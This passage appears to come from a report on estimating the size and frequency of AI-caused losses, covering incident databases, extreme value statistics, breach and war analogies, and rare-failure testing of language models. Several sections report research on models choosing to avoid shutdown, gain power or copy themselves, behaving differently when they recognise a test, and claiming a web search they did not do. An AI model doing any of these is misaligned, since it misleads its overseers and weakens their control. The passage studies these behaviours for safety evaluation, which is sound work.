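Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing two periods instead of relying on either total. If a database misses the same share of incidents in both periods, the error cancels when one count is divided by the other. This assumes that reporting habits stay constant, but a new law, a famous lawsuit or an editor's search through Kosovo's local news can change them. For a tail, the missing share would have to stay constant at every size of loss. Mengesha and colleagues also separate changes in harm from changes in exposure, the number of opportunities for harm.

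Epidemiologists often estimate missing cases by capture–recapture, which compares two incomplete lists. If one database has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁·n₂/m.

With 100 incidents in one database, 200 in the other and 40 in both, the estimated total is 500. The method assumes that the databases collect incidents independently and that every incident has the same chance of appearing in a given database. The AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news reports, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too small. An incident that both parties have kept secret has no chance of appearing in either database.

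An analyst could apply the method separately to losses of different sizes and look for a size above which the two lists match almost completely. But two databases that draw on the same newspapers will both include the famous incidents however many others they miss, so a close match would not show that the record is complete above that size. Seismologists can judge completeness better for small earthquakes, because they know where their instruments are and how weak a tremor each can detect.

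The most direct correction is to weight each recorded loss by 1/r(x), so that a loss with a 10% chance of being recorded counts as ten. For a power law, this amounts to adding β to the observed tail index. But β cannot be estimated from the record alone. An observed index of 1 is consistent with a true index of 1 if there is no bias, 1.5 if β = 0.5, or 0.7 if there is concealment and β = −0.3. All three cases produce the same curve until reporting becomes complete, and a bend in the curve at that point could also be a real feature of the losses.

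Estimating β requires information from outside the record. Analysts could survey a random sample of businesses about all their AI losses, including unreported ones, and compare the answers with the databases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are too common or too private for incident reports. A survey of 10,000 businesses could show how reporting changes as losses grow from $10,000 to $1 million, but it would probably include hardly any losses above $100 million, so analysts would still have to assume that the same relationship continues for the largest losses.

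## Data from a technology that keeps changing

Even a complete record of AI losses would mostly describe systems that people have since replaced. An analyst who fits one curve to several years of losses assumes that the process behind them is stationary. If losses seem to be getting worse, at least four changes could be responsible: more use of AI, larger typical losses, a heavier tail, or a new harm pathway.

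Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 losses a year, and their sizes follow a power law with α = 1.2 above a minimum of $10,000. The table compares this starting point with four possible changes.

| Change | Median loss | Losses above $1 million a year | Losses above $100 million a year | Typical largest loss of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18,000 | 4 | 0.016 | $3.2 million |
| Ten times as much use | $18,000 | 40 | 0.16 | $22 million |
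| Every loss 6.8 times as large | $121,000 | 40 | 0.16 | $22 million |
| Tail index falls from 1.2 to 0.9 | $22,000 | 16 | 0.25 | $22 million |
| New pathway with 10 losses a year, each above $3.2 million | $18,000 | 14 | 0.17 | $23 million |

The largest loss is almost the same after all four changes, so an analyst can't tell from it which one happened. Ten times the use produces the same number of losses at every size above $68,000 as making each loss 6.8 times as large. To tell these two changes apart, an analyst needs data on small losses or on use. An insurer needs to know which of the four changes happened because more use leaves the average loss at $60,000 per incident, while a tail index of 0.9 makes it infinite.

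Pooling data from different periods can also create a heavy tail, even when no single period has one. Suppose losses within each month follow an exponential distribution, but the average loss varies between months. If the reciprocal of that average also follows an exponential distribution, the pooled losses follow a GPD with ξ = 1, which has an infinite mean.

### How more use produces larger records

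For a power law, the typical largest of N losses grows in proportion to N^(1/α). If the technology stays the same, ten times the use brings ten times as many losses, and with α = 1.2 the largest is typically about 6.8 times as large (10^(1/1.2)). The factor is 3.2 if α is 2 and 27 if α is 0.7. With an exponential tail, ten times as many losses would add only 2.3 times the average loss to the typical largest one.

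Totals can grow faster than use for the same reason. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 for the number of personal records stolen in a data breach. At that value, the total number of stolen records grows with time t roughly as t^1.4 even if breaches occur at a constant rate, so doubling the time typically multiplies the total by 2.7. They conclude that this mechanism alone would make the internet seem more and more dangerous.

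### Extreme value models that change over time

A non-stationary extreme value model lets some of its parameters change. For losses above a threshold u, one version gives the expected number above x in period t as

E(t)·ρ(t)·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ(t)]^(−1/ξ).

E(t) is exposure, such as the number of queries, and ρ(t) is the number of exceedances per unit of exposure. The scale σ(t) often has the form exp(a + bt), which keeps it positive. The analyst can replace time with a covariate, which is a measured quantity that might explain the change, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete.

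More use increases E, and a heavier tail increases ξ. Larger typical losses can increase both ρ and σ. Under a pure power law, though, σ equals ξu, so larger typical losses increase only ρ if the threshold u is fixed. A new harm pathway needs a separate term with its own parameters, which the analyst can't estimate from losses that haven't happened yet.

Analysts usually hold ξ fixed because the data are too limited to estimate it precisely. Suppose there are 50 exceedances before a certain date and 50 after it, and ξ was 0.8 before that date. The standard error of each estimate is at least 0.25, so ξ would have to rise by more than 1 for a test to have a good chance of detecting the change, and a model with a trend in ξ would mostly fit noise.

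Fixing ξ means assuming that losses can become larger or more frequent while the tail keeps its shape. This may be reasonable for floods at one place on a river. It is harder to defend for AI, because an agent with access to a company's bank account can cause losses that a chatbot without it cannot. If ξ has increased, a model with a fixed ξ fits the change by adjusting σ or ρ instead and underestimates the largest losses.

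### How much history to include

Including more years makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes a mixture of old and new systems. In the table, a database gains 500 losses a year, 5% of them exceed the threshold, and ξ is 0.8. Trout and colleagues report that task length for coding agents doubles every four months, and the third column applies that pace to the whole window.

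| Data window | Exceedances | Increase in task length | 95% interval for ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 2 times | −0.4 to 2.0 |
| 1 year | 25 | 8 times | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| 2 years | 50 | 64 times | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 4 years | 100 | 4,096 times | 0.4 to 1.2 |

With four months of data, the analyst can't tell whether losses have an upper limit or an infinite mean. Using four years of data narrows the uncertainty interval, but most of the losses then come from systems far less capable than current ones, and the interval doesn't account for the error from pooling losses across such different systems.

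Car insurers have a much easier version of this problem. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about ten years for cars and eight months for AI agents. Five years of data therefore cover half a cycle for cars but more than seven for AI agents. Rapid growth in AI incidents helps a little, because it makes recent systems a larger share of the record. An analyst can keep older data by adding a covariate, but must then assume that the covariate affects losses in the same way for old and new systems.

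### Incidents per unit of use

Separating more use from more dangerous systems requires a measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues designed their incident-to-usage index as a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The incident side averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation and reports of child abuse material
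- Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and the same kind of reports
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which there were 173 from 2023 to 2025.

The usage side averages the numbers of Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages and tokens (the units of text that models process), along with business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to balance the other four, which mostly reflect consumers. Before averaging, each series that has 2023 data is divided by its 2023 value.

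By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so it relied only on company disclosures, which have little 2023 data. Leaving out a single series gave ratios between 11% and 31% of the 2023 level.

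These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't remove weaknesses that several series share. The incident data combine actual harms, prevented harms and unproven allegations. Company disclosures increase when a company gets better at detecting misuse, and news-based counts vary with media attention. On the usage side, newer models often use many more tokens for a small improvement in an answer. The index also has only three yearly points.

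The size of the fall depends heavily on which series are compared. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Trout and colleagues think better detection may hide a larger improvement in the OpenAI figure.

The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Several co-authors work for the insurers Generali and QBE or the broker Aon. Insurers benefit if businesses believe AI is risky enough to need insurance but safe enough to insure. Other co-authors come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, and according to the report, its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

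### Are the worst losses really growing?

The index measures how often things go wrong, not how badly. Trout and colleagues separately claim that the upper bound of severity is rising, based on individual cases such as the Air Canada chatbot in 2022 and the solar company's lawsuit in 2025. It is unclear whether the upper bound has risen more than it would have from a greater number of incidents alone.

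If N₁ losses in one year and N₂ in another come from the same power law, the chance that the second year's largest loss is at least R times the first year's is approximately

1/(1 + R^α·N₁/N₂).

Suppose incidents doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, so that 2025 had eight times as many as 2022. With α = 1.2, the typical largest loss in 2025 would be 5.7 times as large as in 2022. The chance that the largest loss grew at least tenfold would be 34%, and the chance that it grew at least a hundredfold would be 3%. With α = 0.65, which is typical of published estimates for cyber losses, these chances rise to 64% and 29%.

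The Air Canada case cost the airline less than C$1,000, while the solar company claims to have lost tens of millions of dollars. The claimed loss is more than 10,000 times larger. The chance of an increase that large is about 1 in 8,000 if α = 1.2 and 2% if α = 0.65. If the company's claim is taken at face value, more use is unlikely to explain the increase.

But the cases don't show that severity has grown faster than the number of incidents would predict, because the comparison doesn't use the largest loss from each year. The Air Canada case became famous for the legal question it raised, and other AI losses in 2022 may have been far larger. The later figure is also what a plaintiff says it lost, not what a court found.

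A chatbot that misinforms a customer, a search engine that makes false statements about a company and a chatbot blamed for a user's death cause different kinds of loss, so these cases are better evidence of new harm pathways than of a heavier tail. Trout and colleagues expect some of the wrongful-death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Earlier chatbot losses are of little use for estimating how much damage a cyberattack using such a model could do. A proper test for a heavier tail would compare the largest dollar losses within one pathway from year to year, along with the number of incidents.

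### Data breaches as an older example

Data breaches are probably the closest older parallel to AI harms, because computing also changed quickly and researchers can measure a breach's severity by counting stolen records. Three studies disagree about whether breaches got worse.

Maillart and Sornette studied 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States. The number of breaches rose explosively until July 2006 and then leveled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. The estimated tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 applies to breaches of more than about 70,000 records. The growth in stolen records over this period is therefore consistent with an increase in the number of breaches, without a heavier tail.

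Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analyzed 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015. A lognormal distribution fitted breach sizes best, and neither size nor frequency showed a trend, even among breaches of at least 500,000 records. They also showed that yearly totals can mislead. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% increase in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one large breach. In simulations with no trend, the total had a 17.6% chance of rising by at least 282% from one year to the next.

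Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, reached a different conclusion using data on 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records worldwide between 2007 and April 2015. The frequency was stable at about 76 a year, but the estimated tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37, so the tail became heavier. At the later value, a large breach had about a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million records.

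The two later studies tested for different changes. Edwards and colleagues let the median breach size change over time but kept the spread of the lognormal constant, so their model was poorly suited to detecting a tail that grew heavier while the median stayed the same. Wheatley and colleagues let the tail index change, but they combined data from different countries. Large breaches outside the United States became more frequent during the period and averaged 4.2 million records, against 2.9 million for American ones. A changing mix of countries could therefore explain part of the trend, though averages of such heavy-tailed data are unreliable.

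Wheatley and colleagues also estimated the largest possible breach. They fitted a GPD to the logarithms of the 50 largest breach sizes, all above about 5 million records. On a logarithmic scale, a power law becomes exponential, with ξ = 0. Keeping ξ constant over time but letting σ grow, they estimated ξ at −0.78, with a standard error of 0.15. This implied a maximum of about 200 million records in 2015, which they expected to grow by 50% in five years. Lognormal sizes, which have no maximum, can also give a negative ξ on this scale, but usually one much closer to zero.

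Yahoo disclosed in December 2016 that thieves had taken data from 1 billion accounts. In October 2017 it raised the number to all 3 billion, according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). Hackett (2017), in *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts*, dates the theft to August 2013, so it had already happened when Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum size of a breach. It was about 15 times their estimate. A second theft from Yahoo, in 2014, affected more than 500 million accounts and also exceeded their estimate.

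Wheatley and colleagues had warned that the limit might not hold, because extreme value theory can't account for a kind of event that isn't in the data. They noted that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people. The size of the largest databases would have been a better guide to the worst possible breach than the 50 largest breaches on record.

The other two curves allowed for a breach of 3 billion records. The lognormal estimates of Edwards and colleagues imply a yearly chance of 0.1% to 0.2%. A power law with Maillart and Sornette's tail index and 76 large breaches a year implies about 3%. The breach rules out the estimated maximum, but a single breach isn't enough to show which curve is right.

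### How long it takes to confirm a change

A real decline in the largest harms can take generations to confirm. Few large wars have broken out between countries since the Second World War, and many researchers see this "long peace" as evidence that war has become less likely. Clauset (2019) tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter. A large war began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards.

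Clauset simulated histories with no underlying change by keeping the starting year of each war and drawing its size at random from all the recorded sizes. In 62% of these simulations, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. When he extended the simulations into the future, he found that the postwar pattern would have to last until about 2103 to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become distinguishable only a few decades sooner.

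Confirming a decline in how often events occur depends more on the number of events than on the number of years. The stationary model would predict about 21 large wars between 1940 and 2103, while the postwar pace would have produced about 13. For AI losses that occur once every two years on average, confirming a similar decline would take about 40 years, and the technology would change many times before then.

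Clauset accepts that a change may have occurred despite his result, but argues that it can't have been dramatic. In an interview with Nautilus, he put the wait at 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information on who fights, where and why might shorten it.

Other methods do find changes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates when the distribution of war sizes shifted, without choosing the dates in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also estimates a change in 1950, but lists 1939 and 1965 as likely dates too.

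Such dates are hard to estimate. Fagan and colleagues tested standard methods on samples of 600 values from a power law whose tail index rose from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most methods failed to detect exactly one change. One of the most successful methods allowed at most one change, yet only about a fifth of the changes it detected were within eight observations of the true location. An analyst of AI losses would probably have far fewer than 600 dollar figures.

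Clauset also objects to dividing war deaths by world population, as some researchers do. Dividing this way assumes that deaths would otherwise rise in proportion to population, and it nearly always produces an apparent decline because population has grown so much. The same objection applies to the incident-to-usage index. If AI use grows 19-fold but much of the added use is for harmless tasks, incidents per unit of use will fall even if dangerous uses are no safer.

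### Sudden jumps

Models that assume gradual trends can't predict a sudden jump in harm. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple model in which a jump occurs when a control parameter c crosses a critical value c₀. Below c₀, the AI system remains in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears or becomes unstable, and the system moves to a state where losses can be very large. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then close to the chance of crossing c₀, so keeping c well below c₀ would limit the tail.

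The model is not based on data, and Perrier doesn't specify what c stands for, which could be computing power, a system's degree of independence or the intensity of attacks on it. The main theorem assumes that losses grow without limit as c approaches c₀ from above, but in the worked example they grow as c moves further above c₀, in proportion to (c − c₀)^k for some k. If c − c₀ has a tail index of a, the loss has a tail index of a/k. The loss therefore has a power-law tail only if c already has one, so the example assumes the heavy tail instead of explaining it.

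Still, a jump like the one in the model is a real possibility, and it could produce a dragon king. While c stays below c₀, the loss record is the same whether the system is far from the threshold or about to cross it. Finding the threshold in advance would require measuring the AI system itself.

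## Forecasting rare failures by testing the models themselves

Developers can learn how often an AI model fails by running it as many times as their budget allows before release, instead of waiting for incidents. The results then describe the new model rather than its predecessors. But tests are much smaller than deployment, so they can miss failures that would happen often in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a probability of 1 in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. Even a million test messages without a failure would not rule out a rate of 3 in a million, or 7,500 failures a day.

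### A failure probability for each query

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Running a query once shows only whether that one answer was a failure, but a tester can estimate the query's failure probability by running it many times, even if it usually gets a safe answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that are too rare for the test to contain. Much of the risk after release often comes from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities, so they extrapolate the highest values from the test. The method has four steps:

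1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.63 when p is 1 in a million, −1.53 when p is 1 in 100 and 0.37 when p is 1 in 2.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Find the score that 1 query in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). This is the forecast for the highest failure probability among n queries.

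The score can take any value, but the last conversion always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Using a straight line assumes the scores have an exponential-like tail (ξ = 0), one of the three tail types in extreme value theory. This tail describes how failure probabilities vary between queries, not how losses vary in size.

Suppose 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−6), and 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again.

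| Number of queries | Highest failure probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. A million queries after release would produce slightly more than one failure on average.

With only ten scores, the slope of the line has a standard error of at least 30%, by the 1/√k rule for tail estimates. In the example, about 1 query in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time. If the scores rose 30% faster beyond the first 1,000 queries, the figure would be 1 in 80 million, and if they rose 30% more slowly, 1 in 1.3 trillion.

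### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. Most of the tests used the exact probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

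The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A comparison method fitted a lognormal distribution to the negative logarithms of all the failure probabilities. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, probably because the fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the lognormal. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

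A second experiment measured how often Claude would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, when no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when forecasts are most needed. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

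In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate to a deployment a million times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would take millions to billions of queries.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

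The method needs a failure probability for every query, and it takes tens of thousands of answers to measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling, which collects answers from a version of the model that fails more often and reweights them. For k answers x₁, …, x_k, the estimate is

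(1/k) Σ h(x_i)·p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives every failing answer 1,000 times as often. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 would be failures. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the total is about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

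The actual gain is smaller because the ratio p/q varies from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also asked five fairly small models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The table compares the results with those from a single test in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

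| Model | Questions that fail in a single test | Questions that fail at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of questions appear to fail at least once, even for a perfectly safe model. For Olmo, 17.9% of questions appeared to fail, so the judge probably flagged fewer than 1 harmless answer in 10,000, but such mistakes could still account for some of the apparent failures.

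Small changes in wording can greatly change a failure probability. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimates often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate rose about 300-million-fold, from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check realistically by direct sampling. A developer who tests only one wording therefore learns little about the risk from users who ask for the same thing in other words.

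Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to accurately forecast the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%. This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the questions at random, so nearly every question had rewordings in both groups.

### When the estimate is zero

Importance sampling can fail badly for the rarest events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how likely a random input was to make a very small language model produce a particular next word. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose words with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

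Importance sampling did best overall, but its estimate is zero if no sampled input triggers the event. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version splits each record of that activity into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent.

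A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the recombination method tended to guess too high. When the scoring penalized high and low guesses about equally, the paper's own method did better than recombination in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When the scoring penalized low guesses much more heavily, recombination could do better because of its upward bias. The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate one.

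A newer method by Liu and colleagues samples only from the original model, so it needs no failure-prone version. Its estimates are provably correct on average, but they can still be too low in most runs, as an average of heavy-tailed losses can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, but only in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes so much computing.

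### Kinds of input missing from the test

The forecast can be wrong even when the failure probabilities are exact. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the error of the straight-line method into three parts.

Noise comes from which queries happen to end up in the test. Its distribution is the same for every model except in scale. With ten scores, it tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

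Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to scores that do not follow one. The forecast is too high if the highest scores level off as the number of queries grows, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The remaining error comes from kinds of input that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual and dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 queries would contain nine on average. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the common queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

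Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public data set. They measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts. Curvature may have contributed, but the results suggest that the earlier experiments were unusually favorable to the method. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given substance by giving one model a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real users.

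A better curve cannot make up for inputs missing from the test. Two models could give identical answers to every common query while only one of them fails on a rare kind. A test containing only common queries would give both models the same scores, so any method that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both, and that forecast will be wrong for at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can predict a model's scores on rare inputs from common inputs that carry little information about the rare ones.

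The argument applies only when the common inputs are uninformative, and testers can sometimes obtain other information. If they know that a rare kind of input exists and how common it is, they can include extra examples of it and give each one less weight.

Testers can at least estimate how often kinds of failure that nobody has thought of will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the kinds of failure seen exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 sessions each showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other session, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that remains valid however often a developer checks it.

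The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The 3/n rule implies that much lower limits would take far more sessions.

### Training a model to be more predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, made a forecast from the test, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so they blocked adjustments that would directly raise an input's risk. In a trial without this safeguard, the forecasts improved but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

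In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Specially designed attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords not used in training, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each achieved a factor below 6.

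In the other main experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, which was no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform well. When both methods had a statistical correction, forecastability training did better, with a factor of 52 compared with 26. On the toxic prompts, a version of forecastability training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

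With this approach, the training data rather than the test data must contain the rare kinds of input, so the developer needs a large enough training set. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on kinds that had appeared in training. A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. For example, the password score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have leaked the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the larger trained models and found no leaks.

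### Tests on working agents

Agents that use software tools are harder to test than chatbots. One session can involve hundreds of actions that change files or outside systems, and letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model by replaying past usage. For chatbots, they take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the misbehavior rates after release.

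For the newest model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

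They also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second language model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of the original session. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could not tell them apart. Realism matters because models can often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the forecast.

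Realistic replays still miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). Unlike the straight-line method, neither their method nor the one by Li and colleagues tries to extrapolate to particular failures rarer than those in the sample.

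### From failure rates to losses

All these forecasts assume that use after release resembles the test, or differs from it in a known way. This assumption breaks when use changes over time or users learn from each other. In the invented example above, the model fails once in 15 tries on the worst of a million queries. Someone who discovers that query can repeat it 100 times, with a 99.9% chance of at least one failure, and then share it. New tools and permissions also create failures that old queries cannot trigger.

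A failure rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. Two agents might each delete a database once in a million sessions, but one might delete a test copy and the other a hospital's patient records. An insurer would need to combine the failure rate with a model of severity.

More testing cannot remove this gap. A failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per session would almost certainly not appear in a million test sessions. If it cost $1 trillion, it would still add $1,000 to the expected loss of every session. Li and colleagues note that sampling cannot put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited harm.

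## Whether data can show that a harm is bounded

A million test sessions and a thousand recorded incidents share a weakness: an event too rare to turn up in them leaves no trace. This limits what data can show about the largest possible loss. Three claims about a harm pathway are easy to confuse:

- No loss exceeds a named amount M, such as $1 billion.
- Some limit exists, though its size is unknown.
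- No limit exists.

A hypothesis is verifiable if a test with a controlled error rate will eventually confirm it when it is true, and refutable if such a test will eventually reject it when it is false. Data can refute the claim that a harm never exceeds a specific amount, but can't verify it. They can neither verify nor refute the claim that some limit exists, or the claim that no limit exists. An analyst who assumes that harms follow a particular curve can conclude more, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

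### A named limit

One loss of $2 billion refutes the claim that no loss exceeds $1 billion. If the claim is false, a loss above $1 billion will eventually appear, provided that incidents are independent and someone records the amount correctly. If 1 incident in 10,000 causes a loss that large, the chance of seeing at least one in 30,000 incidents is about 95%.

A record with no extreme losses cannot confirm that a harm is bounded. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 incidents with an average loss of $200,000 and no loss near $1 billion. Now suppose that 1 incident in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 trillion, while all the others are as the record suggests. A sample of 1,000 incidents would include no trillion-dollar loss 90% of the time, and the company's record would then look the same as if such losses were impossible. Yet these rare losses add $100 million to the expected loss per incident,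 500 times the recorded average.

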